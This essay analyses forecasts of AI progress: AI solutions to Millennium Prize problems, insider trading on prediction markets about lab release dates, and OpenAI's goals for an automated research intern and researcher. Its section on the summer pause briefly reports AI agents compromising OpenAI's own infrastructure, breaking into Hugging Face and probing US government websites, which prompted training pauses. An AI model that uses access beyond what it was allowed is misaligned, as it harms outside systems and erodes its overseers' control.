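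At the end of the podcast's discussion of the bet, the host asked whether models would be solving Millennium Prize problems a year later. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and six were still open. Wei replied that models were "still very far away". He based this on how long people need to think about a problem. A grade-school problem takes a good mathematician a few seconds, an IMO problem takes a brilliant student an hour and a half, and a research result takes about 1,500 hours. The Millennium problems had occupied whole fields for lifetimes.

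His own figures implied a shorter delay than "very far away" suggests. By his account, going from five seconds to an hour and a half, about a thousandfold increase, had taken about two years. At the same pace, a further 100,000-fold increase, to 150,000 hours, would take about three years and four months, which points to late 2028.

The first solution came much sooner than that, on 5 September 2026, when an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It showed that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Wei's answer was literally correct for the year the host had asked about, but only by about five weeks.

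OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the work took about 88 hours and that the successful group ran around 10,000 AI agents at once. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of human thought, but the total suggests that Wei may have been roughly right about how much thinking a Millennium problem needs and wrong that it had to take years, since thousands of agents could work in parallel. His team had already used parallel computing for the IMO.

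Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. AI had now solved two of the six open Millennium problems, less than sixteen months after Wei called the Millennium problems very far away.

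### A rumour and a mathematician

Neither date depended only on how capable the models were. OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September because its researchers had heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI later traced this exaggerated rumour to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who at the time had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The rumour helped to produce a solution to a Millennium problem, like the self-fulfilling forecasts that Simon studied.

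Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost "millions of dollars", and that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his work. OpenAI denies having seen his work before its release. Either way, whoever could assign 10,000 agents to a problem had great influence over when OpenAI solved it. Anyone forecasting in July 2025 that a solution would come by September 2026 had to predict the decision to assign those agents as well as the model's ability.

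Alpöge's influence was closer to Wei's. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit in a statement reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He chose the starting ideas and the setting in which to combine them, and then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

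One rough comparison comes from August 2026, when Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude failed, but it improved a known result on a related question. This fits Marcus's view, but Alpöge also had three more months of progress in AI and mathematics to draw on. Nobody has shown how long Claude would have needed without him.

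### Why insiders can underrate their own work

When Wei called gold in 2025 unlikely, he presumably hadn't yet developed the technique that won it. A researcher can't include in a forecast the details of an idea she hasn't had, though she can allow for the chance that somebody will have a good one. That chance is easy to underestimate when every method she knows falls short.

Insiders also see more of a model's failures than outsiders, who mostly see finished results. Wei read many of the model's attempted proofs and knew that it struggled with combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. But an insider at a large company may know little about other projects there. Brown said the gold surprised even people at OpenAI, so his colleague may not have known about Wei's latest results.

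Caution is also safer for a researcher's reputation. Few people will complain that Wei beat his own forecast, but promising gold and then getting silver would have been embarrassing. This pressure seems weaker in a private conversation with Brown than in a published interview, so it probably affected the second forecast more than the first.

Brown himself was too pessimistic the following year. When OpenAI tried its new model on the Millennium problems, he said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Trying still made sense, because a small chance of solving one was worth a few million dollars to the company.

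AI researchers don't always underrate AI, though. Simon and McCarthy were far too optimistic about chess. Hsu, who had much the same information as Wei in July 2025, wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems by the next year, and they were.

### The bets that loyalty removes

Academics who fear being publicly wrong may avoid either side of a bet, but loyalty to a team discourages only bets on failure. Suppose ten employees think a project has a 60% chance of success and another ten think it has a 10% chance, for an average of 35%. If eight of the doubters won't bet against their colleagues, the average among the remaining twelve is about 52%. If all ten refuse, the optimists have nobody to bet with, and an outsider who finds no bets may wrongly conclude that everyone agreed.

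The missing bet at OpenAI makes its staff look more farsighted than they were, because one of them would have lost money on his doubts. When a project fails, the missing bets would have shown that somebody expected the failure.

A company still has a good reason to discourage such bets. Wei's team relied on other groups for models and computing power, and bets could have let people in those groups gain from its failure. An anonymous poll without prizes would avoid this problem. Brown's colleague could have put the probability at one in three, or one in fifty, without betting against anyone.

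## Lab employees and prediction markets on release dates

Brown's colleague turned down a bet that his whole team might have heard about. An online prediction market would have let him make a similar bet against strangers, under a pseudonym. These markets list contracts on when laboratories will release products, and journalists and investors read the prices as forecasts. Some of the bets that set a price may come from people who have seen the launch plan or who can change it. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets.

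### How a release-date market works

On Polymarket, the largest of these markets, each question has Yes shares and No shares. A winning share pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, explain that traders can always exchange $1 in a digital currency for one share of each kind, so the two prices add up to about $1. Someone who buys Yes at 20 cents risks 20 cents to gain 80, so the implied probability is 20%. Traders can also sell their shares before the deadline.

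Polymarket traders could bet on whether OpenAI would release a web browser by 24 October 2025. According to the terms on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, it had to be a standalone browser that the public could use in at least one country, which included an open beta but not a closed one. The main source for resolution was OpenAI's own announcements, so the company controlled both the release and the main evidence for it. The market was small, with 206 traders and $365,000 in trades.

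Polymarket had listed the same question with deadlines at the end of July and August. Fan and colleagues call such a set a deadline ladder, and show why a single price can mislead. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike that year was likely, but gave it only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of happening by 28 February if it happened that year.

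Prediction markets are generally less accurate about when something will happen than about whether it will. Fan and colleagues studied 282 ladders (sets of markets on the same event with different deadlines) on geopolitical conflicts and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. A day before the first report of an event, prices were on the right side of 50% for 56% of unscheduled events, but for all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were public. Product launches fall between the two because only the staff know the schedule. If prices suddenly shift strongly toward an unannounced date, a trader may have seen the schedule.

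### The dismissal and the 13 new wallets

Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Wired's report on the firing at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff in an internal message that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned a release date.

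Wired also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain under a wallet address, so anyone can see the bets but not who made them. Unusual Whales looked at OpenAI-related bets since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. Many of the positions were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded from that wallet again.

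The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser in October 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history staked $309,486 on the right outcome, or about $24,000 each. The total equals 85% of all trading in the 24 October contract, so the bets probably covered several deadlines.

Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes a new wallet that staked $40,000 on a launch by the end of October and made $7,000. It must have paid about 85 cents per share (40/47), so other traders already thought the launch very likely, which makes the bet look less daring. Still, few people would risk $40,000 from a new account to win $7,000 unless they were quite sure.

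The pattern justifies an investigation, but it proves much less than it seems to. One person could have opened all 13 wallets. The published figure also counts only wallets that bet on the right outcome. If a dozen other new wallets had staked similar sums on the wrong one, the cluster would look more like ordinary gambling.

In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened over 93,000 Polymarket markets for bets that were unusually large, well timed, profitable and one-sided, and flagged 210,718 pairs of a wallet and a market. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. But if insiders always won and the other flagged traders won half the time, only about 40% of the flagged bets would have come from insiders. The true share could be lower, because the screening counted profit as a sign of insider trading. Mitts and Ofir include the browser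 launch among their examples and accept that they can't rule out coincidence.

Even if a trader knew the release date, she may not have worked at OpenAI. She could have been a contractor, a journalist briefed in advance or the flatmate of someone who knew. Macey and Enriques (2026) point out in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* that trading data alone can't establish that anyone breached a duty. The data also can't show whether the trader only knew the date or helped set it.

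Prices are an even poorer guide to leaks than wallets. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to measure how much of each market's price movement came before the public news. Of 12,708 markets, he could calculate a score for 88, and only 12 of those scores held up when he slightly changed the assumed time of the news. One difficulty is that a "by Friday" price tends to fall as the days pass without a launch. If the launch comes on Friday afternoon, the price will have moved the wrong way all week even though no one misled the market. This matters for release dates because 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a given date.

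### The engineer who can delay a launch

Three people at a lab might trade on a release date. The contractor who prints the launch posters knows the date but can't change it. An engineer who must approve the launch can delay it, even if she knows little about the rest of the schedule. A launch director knows the date and can move it.

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Friday. A Yes share in "released by Friday" costs 80 cents, which matches the true probability of 80% if everyone does their job as usual. An engineer at the lab can delay the launch a week by asking for another round of tests. She buys 10,000 No shares at 20 cents each, for $2,000.

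If she then does her job as usual, she has a 20% chance of collecting $10,000, so on average she breaks even. If she asks for the tests, and this cuts the chance of a Friday launch to 2%, her expected payout rises to $9,800. The delay is worth (0.98 − 0.20) × $10,000 = $7,800 to her. Her main risk is getting caught. If losing her job would cost her $500,000, a 1.6% chance of losing it cancels the gain.

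The size of the market also limits her. Buying thousands of No shares pushes up their price, and in a market as small as the one on OpenAI's browser, she would soon run out of people willing to sell cheaply.

A more innocent version of this story still breaks the rules. The engineer finds a real fault on Wednesday, decides to ask for more tests, and buys No shares before telling anyone. The delay would have happened without the bet, so she is trading on inside information about her own decision. The price falls exactly as it did before. She may not be certain whether the fault would have seemed as serious without the $7,800.

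### Reading a sudden price move

If "by Friday" drops from 80 cents to 15, a reader should look at the later deadlines first. These invented prices show how a short delay differs from a serious problem:

| Deadline | Before | Traders expect a one-week delay | Traders expect major repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This Friday | 80¢ | 15¢ | 15¢ |
| Next Friday | 90¢ | 85¢ | 20¢ |
| End of next month | 95¢ | 94¢ | 55¢ |

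The later prices can't identify the trader, and what the drop means depends on who she is.

If the poster contractor caused the drop, it is good evidence about the date. It may also be a sign that the model isn't ready, since someone else had already decided on the delay, presumably for reasons to do with the product. But a reader seldom knows whether the trader was informed. Suppose half of such drops come from people who know of a delay, in which case the chance of a Friday launch is 5%, and half come from unfounded rumours, in which case it is 80%. The reader should then put the chance at 42.5%, well above the new price.

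The speed of the drop gives a little evidence of how many people know. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that a single trader with private information can buy gradually to keep her costs down, while several have to race each other, which moves the price much faster. A sudden move may therefore mean that the news has spread, or just that the deadline is close.

If the engineer caused the drop, it is weak evidence of whether the model is ready, and it may not lead to a delay. Suppose other traders copy her and the price of No rises from 20 cents to 85. She can sell her 10,000 shares for a profit of $6,500 and then approve the launch on time. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that large traders and automated wallets appear to copy likely insiders in Polymarket's military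 markets.

The engineer can block a launch but can't cause one alone, so a sudden rise in the price of Yes is more likely to come from someone who knows the date than from someone influencing it. The 13 browser wallets bet correctly on a launch, so if they belonged to insiders, those people probably knew the date but hadn't set it.

The director is the exception, because she may be able to order a launch as well as stop one. Her trades are therefore the best guide to the release date, but the worst guide to how likely that date was without her intervention. She also makes more per share by causing the outcome the market considers unlikely. If Yes costs 80 cents, she can make 80 cents on each No share by postponing. If Yes costs 20 cents, she can make 80 cents on each Yes share by launching. At 50 cents, she makes only 50 cents either way. A price near 0 or 100 cents is therefore less reassuring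 when she is able to trade.

A reader can take this suspicion too far. In an experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who merely suspected manipulation made worse decisions because they ignored useful prices. Following the most successful accounts may not help. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts profited from the timing of geopolitical events, but no group's trades helped to predict an event within days once the current price was taken into account.

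### What the rules change

Polymarket used to be fairly relaxed about insiders. In 2025 its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In March 2026 Polymarket published rules against trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, trading on illegal tips, and trading by anyone with enough authority or influence to affect the outcome. The rules also cover the offshore venue where most of Polymarket's trading happens, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026).

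Under these rules, the contractor, the engineer and the director should not bet. But traders may use some private knowledge. In an example from Polymarket US's *Market Integrity*, someone in a park who overhears a stadium rehearsal may bet on the length of the national anthem. Presumably someone who saw launch banners going up outside a conference centre could bet on the launch too.

Its main US competitor, Kalshi, has a wider ban. Kalshi's *Prohibited and Unlawful Trading Activity* excludes anyone with "any influence, direct or indirect" on the outcome, anyone with access to important non-public information, and employees of the organisation whose data resolves the contract. If OpenAI's announcements decide a contract, the last rule seems to exclude all of OpenAI's staff. Kalshi also checks users' identities. It has begun checking where they work too, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Adds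 Employment Checks, New Safeguards To Fight Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that company policy prohibits staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. That wording doesn't explicitly cover staff influencing the outcomes they bet on, but an engineer's unannounced plan to delay a launch would surely count as confidential.

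Most of the enforcement in 2026 has also concerned inside information. In May, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, alleging that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made $1.2 million using the company's confidential data (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings (Sidley, *Prediction Market Insider Trading Revisited*, 2026). By August, prosecutors had also charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). In September, a KPMG employee reportedly faced charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges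 Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

Kalshi's *Stopping insider trading* describes a candidate for governor of California who bet on his own candidacy, an outcome he could clearly influence. Kalshi's staff noticed after he appeared to show the trade in an online video. An engineer who bet on a delayed release and then quietly asked for more tests would be much harder to catch.

If the rules and prosecutions deter most employees from trading, a larger share of sudden price moves will come from rumours. Suppose only one drop in five comes from someone who knows of a delay, instead of one in two. After the same fall to 15 cents, the reader should put the chance of a Friday launch at 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 65%, up from 42.5%. Better enforcement would protect the market from the engineer but make it less useful to a customer who wants to know the date.

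Macey and Enriques would keep more of the information by letting lawfully informed people trade, but would not list contracts on detailed outcomes that traders can control. They compare these contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which is not legally recognised because it gives the holder a reason to want the stranger dead. A contract on whether a company will release a particular product by Friday seems like one they would exclude. Removing it would end the engineer's temptation, but the public would also lose the forecast.

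### Markets inside companies

An employer can invite its staff to make bets that public exchanges forbid. Microsoft began running internal markets in 2003, and *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) lists a product's schedule and its number of bugs among the subjects. In the best-known case, the price showed that staff expected a product to miss its ship date, which prompted managers to act. Keyrock's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2026) says the market showed the problem weeks before management recognised it, though Keyrock is a trading firm and has an interest in promoting such stories.

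A market price can be a self-defeating forecast if managers act on it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a product ships on time trades at 5 cents, and the managers respond by dropping two features, which raises the chance to 60%. Even if the product then ships on time, the 5 cents was a good estimate of the chance if the managers had changed nothing, which is what they needed to know. An outsider who sees only the early price and the final date can't tell whether the forecast was bad or whether it was a useful warning that the managers acted on.

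Few managers wanted such warnings. In comments on Berg's talk, the economist Robin Hanson called scheduling a big win for the markets and found the low interest in it striking (Hanson (2007), in *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*). One reason he suggested is that people give completion dates that are too early, and bosses like software managers who do this because it seems to signal ability. Such managers gain nothing from a market that predicts a delay.

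Cowgill and Zitzewitz provide the broadest evidence on accuracy in the 2015 version of their study. They compared market prices at Google, Ford and a third firm, named in the earlier version as Koch Industries, with actual outcomes and the firms' own expert forecasts. Company markets cover subjects such as sales, launch dates and demand for product features. Despite having few traders and weak incentives, the markets beat the experts at all three firms, reducing mean squared error by up to 25%. A 25% reduction makes a typical miss about 13% smaller, which is useful but leaves most of the error.

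The most notable bias was optimism at Google. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of its markets, found that new employees tended to be optimistic and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's shares were rising. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to trade alike, so twenty traders in one office may provide far fewer than twenty independent opinions. If a laboratory's internal market gives a 70% chance of an on-time launch, a reader should probably assume the chance is lower, especially if the company's shares have just risen and it has recently hired many people.

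The biases at the three firms generally shrank as traders gained experience, but the companies discontinued the markets. Because of this, Hanson objected that whether the markets "worked" depends on what the word means, according to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015). *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that Google has since started another.

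The engineer can also delay the release when the market is internal, although small prizes and a known identity give her less reason to do so. A company can design the rewards so that nobody gains by harming the project, while still letting people gain by speeding it up. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) summarises a 2009 result that this may cost up to n times as much when n people give forecasts. If rewarding 20 employees for their forecasts would otherwise cost $1,000, this design could cost up to $20,000, which for a large laboratory would be a cheap way to avoid a week's delay.

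## OpenAI's dated goals for automating its own research

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two dated goals for automating the company's own research (OpenAI, 2025). They wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal.

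Few people have more influence over such milestones than these two. They can move staff and computers between projects, and their company decided for itself whether its agents were good enough to count as interns.

### Goals and forecasts in the same livestream

Pachocki introduced the dates as "internal goals and goal timelines" and said OpenAI organised its research around them. He said the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Altman called the 2028 date "our intention, our goal", and said OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". In a post on X about the livestream, he described both dates as internal goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal".

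Both dates were goals, but Altman and Pachocki also made forecasts about them. Altman thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would meet both, and said it had a "realistic shot" at a very important advance by September 2026. Pachocki believed that automated research interns were "actually quite close". Neither gave a probability, and "plausible" would naturally describe a 30% chance but could also describe a 70% chance.

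The reasons Altman and Pachocki gave suggest that the 2026 goal was a more serious forecast than the 2028 goal. Pachocki estimated that current models could do tasks that take people about five hours, and he expected this to increase rapidly. Altman said OpenAI already had many of the pieces it needed and could predict "fairly well" what they would do together. This inside information mainly concerns the following year. They offered little support for the 2028 goal beyond the general trend and their own determination.

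Pachocki used stronger language for at least one other prediction. Altman asked him when OpenAI would have a model dramatically better at writing than GPT-4.5, and he replied that next year was "definitely what I expect". He said nothing so definite about the automated researcher. Altman came closest when he said, while discussing data centres, that if Pachocki's research came to fruition, "which we think it will", OpenAI would need far more computing power than the $1.4 trillion worth it had already committed to. This implies a chance above one half, but Altman gave no date, and he was explaining why the company might want to spend even more.

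News reports left out some of this caution. Bellan (2025) reported that OpenAI was "tracking toward" the two milestones, but the headline, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, turned the second into a flat prediction. A writer at The Information was struck by Pachocki's "very specific prediction", though Pachocki had presented the dates as a plan.

The caveats also reduced what the leaders stood to lose by missing the date. OpenAI finished converting to a public benefit corporation on the day of the livestream (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*), and the new structure made it easier to raise money. An ambitious date helps to attract investors and staff, and a warning that it may be wrong makes a miss less embarrassing. If a leader would gain standing worth $5 million by meeting the date and lose standing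 worth $5 million by missing it, the reputational stake is $10 million. If the warning halves the loss from a miss, the stake falls to $7.5 million. The leader then has less reason to push for the milestone or to define it generously.

### What counted as an intern

OpenAI's 6 September announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman and Pachocki were much vaguer about the term in 2025.

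| | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | "Meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | Carry out well-defined research tasks |
| Length of task | Not stated | Includes tasks of a few days |
| Role of people | Implied by "assistant" and "intern" | Direct the system |
| Computing power | Hundreds of thousands of AI chips | Not stated |

The later definition is clearer about the tasks, but it leaves out acceleration, which was the main test Pachocki described in 2025 and is harder to demonstrate. OpenAI addresses acceleration separately, writing that its findings fit many employees' impression that agents are speeding up research.

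OpenAI was using the few-days standard before it saw the final results, though. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern in the same way on 20 March, more than five months before the announcement. By March OpenAI had seen five months of progress since the livestream, so it may have chosen a standard it expected to meet, but it still risked falling short.

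The definition requires only that the system "can" do such tasks and sets no minimum success rate. Suppose a three-day task has three parts of about eight hours, and an agent completes each part without help 35% of the time. Its chance of completing all three alone is 0.35^3, or about 4%. If a person checks each part and corrects the agent's mistakes, they might finish nearly every time. Both results fit the words "under human direction", though the difference would matter to most employers.

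### Agent-workdays, dollars and interventions

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of one AI agent running, whether or not it produces anything useful. Someone who runs three agents at once for a whole workday uses three agent-workdays.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) overstates the figure by describing it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the figure measures running time and is not evidence that research has become three times faster. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers, because people will spend more and more of their time on the tasks that agents do badly.

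At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Researchers presumably find the agents helpful, although they don't pay for them.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

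OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could skew the published success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate will be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November, in a second post also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Median use had reached $2,400 a day, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day.

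The agents may have improved less than these figures suggest, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If those were the only two kinds of task and the agents' abilities stayed the same, increasing the share of training-run checks from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from about 30% to 47%.

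A change in the mix of tasks could also hide progress. OpenAI had noted in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which should lower the success rate if the agents stay the same. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents would then produce at least as much as ten without, so each would be at least 67% more productive. But the trade was hypothetical, and respondents probably didn't imagine losing their own place on the team.

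### Where the ideas come from

An intern can be useful without original ideas, because well-defined tasks under human direction may not require any. An automated researcher probably does need them, so the quality of the agents' ideas matters more for the March 2028 goal than for the intern goal.

In The Rundown AI's summary of the interviews in OpenAI's November post, researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released in September. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. These are employees' impressions, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but they concern real research.

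### A company that grades its own goal

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements" and then published the grade, and that nobody outside the company can check its work. The objection holds even if every figure is accurate, because OpenAI's leaders, who had some influence over how well the agents worked, had almost complete control over whether to call the result an intern.

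An announcement of success is therefore weak evidence by itself. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 50% chance that the agents would meet a strict standard by September 2026. Suppose also that OpenAI was 95% likely to announce success if they did and 60% likely to announce it if they didn't, because it could use a looser standard. The announcement should raise the outsider's probability only from 50% to about 61%. An admission of failure would be much more informative, lowering the probability from 50% to about 11%.

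The figures OpenAI published with the announcement answer part of the objection. Kahn calls the account "unusually granular", and several details are unflattering. OpenAI disclosed how often people had to intervene and reported that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Gear Live bases much of its criticism on these disclosures.

Readers can apply their own standards to such data. Someone who thinks an intern should complete at least half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks alone can conclude that OpenAI hadn't met the goal, because even in October the figure was 35%. A reader who expects to supervise an intern closely may accept the company's verdict. The two can then say exactly where they disagree, which they couldn't do with only the words "research intern".

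Publishing summary figures doesn't let outsiders check them. Outsiders could check OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad result because the company published the proofs, but the research tasks are mostly internal, and an AI system judged whether they had succeeded. An outside auditor could grade a random sample of the tasks without revealing the company's secrets. OpenAI has argued that the law should require it and other companies to track their progress publicly, but readers would still need somebody independent to check the published numbers.

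Gear Live proposes watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. This is harder to fake, but the speed of releases depends on more than agents. OpenAI's computing power has grown greatly since 2025, which could speed up releases without any help from agents. Its leaders also choose the release dates, and in 2026 they showed they were willing to stop work.

### The summer pause

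On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that month. Some other work resumed sooner under stricter controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI devoted most of the computing power for Astra experiments to testing security and safety improvements.

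A second set of restrictions followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers could run the model only in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power they used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, and the amount they used for other models rose by 17.2%.

OpenAI says the increase offset about 85% of the fall, which is enough to work out the original shares. If Astra-class models originally used A units of computing power and the others used B, then 0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had therefore been using about 25 of every 100 units in the workloads OpenAI analysed. The restrictions removed 15 of those units, but researchers used 13 of them on other models, so total use fell by only about 2%.

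These events show how much power OpenAI's leaders have to delay a particular model. They could stop training within a day, whereas they couldn't have made agents good at research that quickly by ordering it. But they were also responding to events they hadn't planned, so an outsider couldn't have forecast the pause just by knowing their intentions.

Their power over the wider milestone is less clear. Researchers who can't use Astra may still develop methods for automating research on another model and apply them to Astra later, so a two-week pause in one kind of training may delay an automated researcher by much less than two weeks. OpenAI still declared the intern goal met a month later.

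More pauses could add up. In late September OpenAI halted training of its latest models again, after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again. If a two-week pause occurred every three months from October 2026 to March 2028, the six pauses would total 12 weeks. If each pause lasted until OpenAI had solved a difficult safety problem, the delay could be much longer.

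Pachocki, one of the two men who announced the 2028 date, would apparently welcome slowdowns that might cause OpenAI to miss it. In an essay published the same day as the intern announcement, Kahn reports, he wrote that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. He also expected progress to depend increasingly on whether people could monitor AI systems with confidence.

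### What limits would do to the 2028 date

In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up human control.

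Laboratories would need a common measure of capability to apply such limits. A week earlier, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

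A limit of this kind could delay the automated researcher, depending on where laboratories set it. A system that does research about as well as a person might fall below a limit meant for superintelligence. OpenAI could then reach its 2028 goal before having to slow down, once the automated researcher began to produce much better models. If the automated researcher itself needed a model beyond the limit, the date would depend on the safeguards as well as the technology.

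Suppose the technology has a 60% chance of being ready by March 2028 and, if it is ready, OpenAI has a 70% chance of showing adequate safeguards in time. The chance of meeting the goal is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If OpenAI misses the goal, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the research failed or the leaders chose to wait, and the leaders would have a respectable explanation for either.

The proposal makes March 2028 less useful as a forecast of what AI will be able to do, because meeting the date now depends more openly on a decision to proceed. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in September, when it reported "strong progress" towards the goal but said that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, must depend on keeping people in control. The proposal would bind nobody until laboratories agreed on the limits, and a company might be reluctant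 to wait if its rivals didn't.

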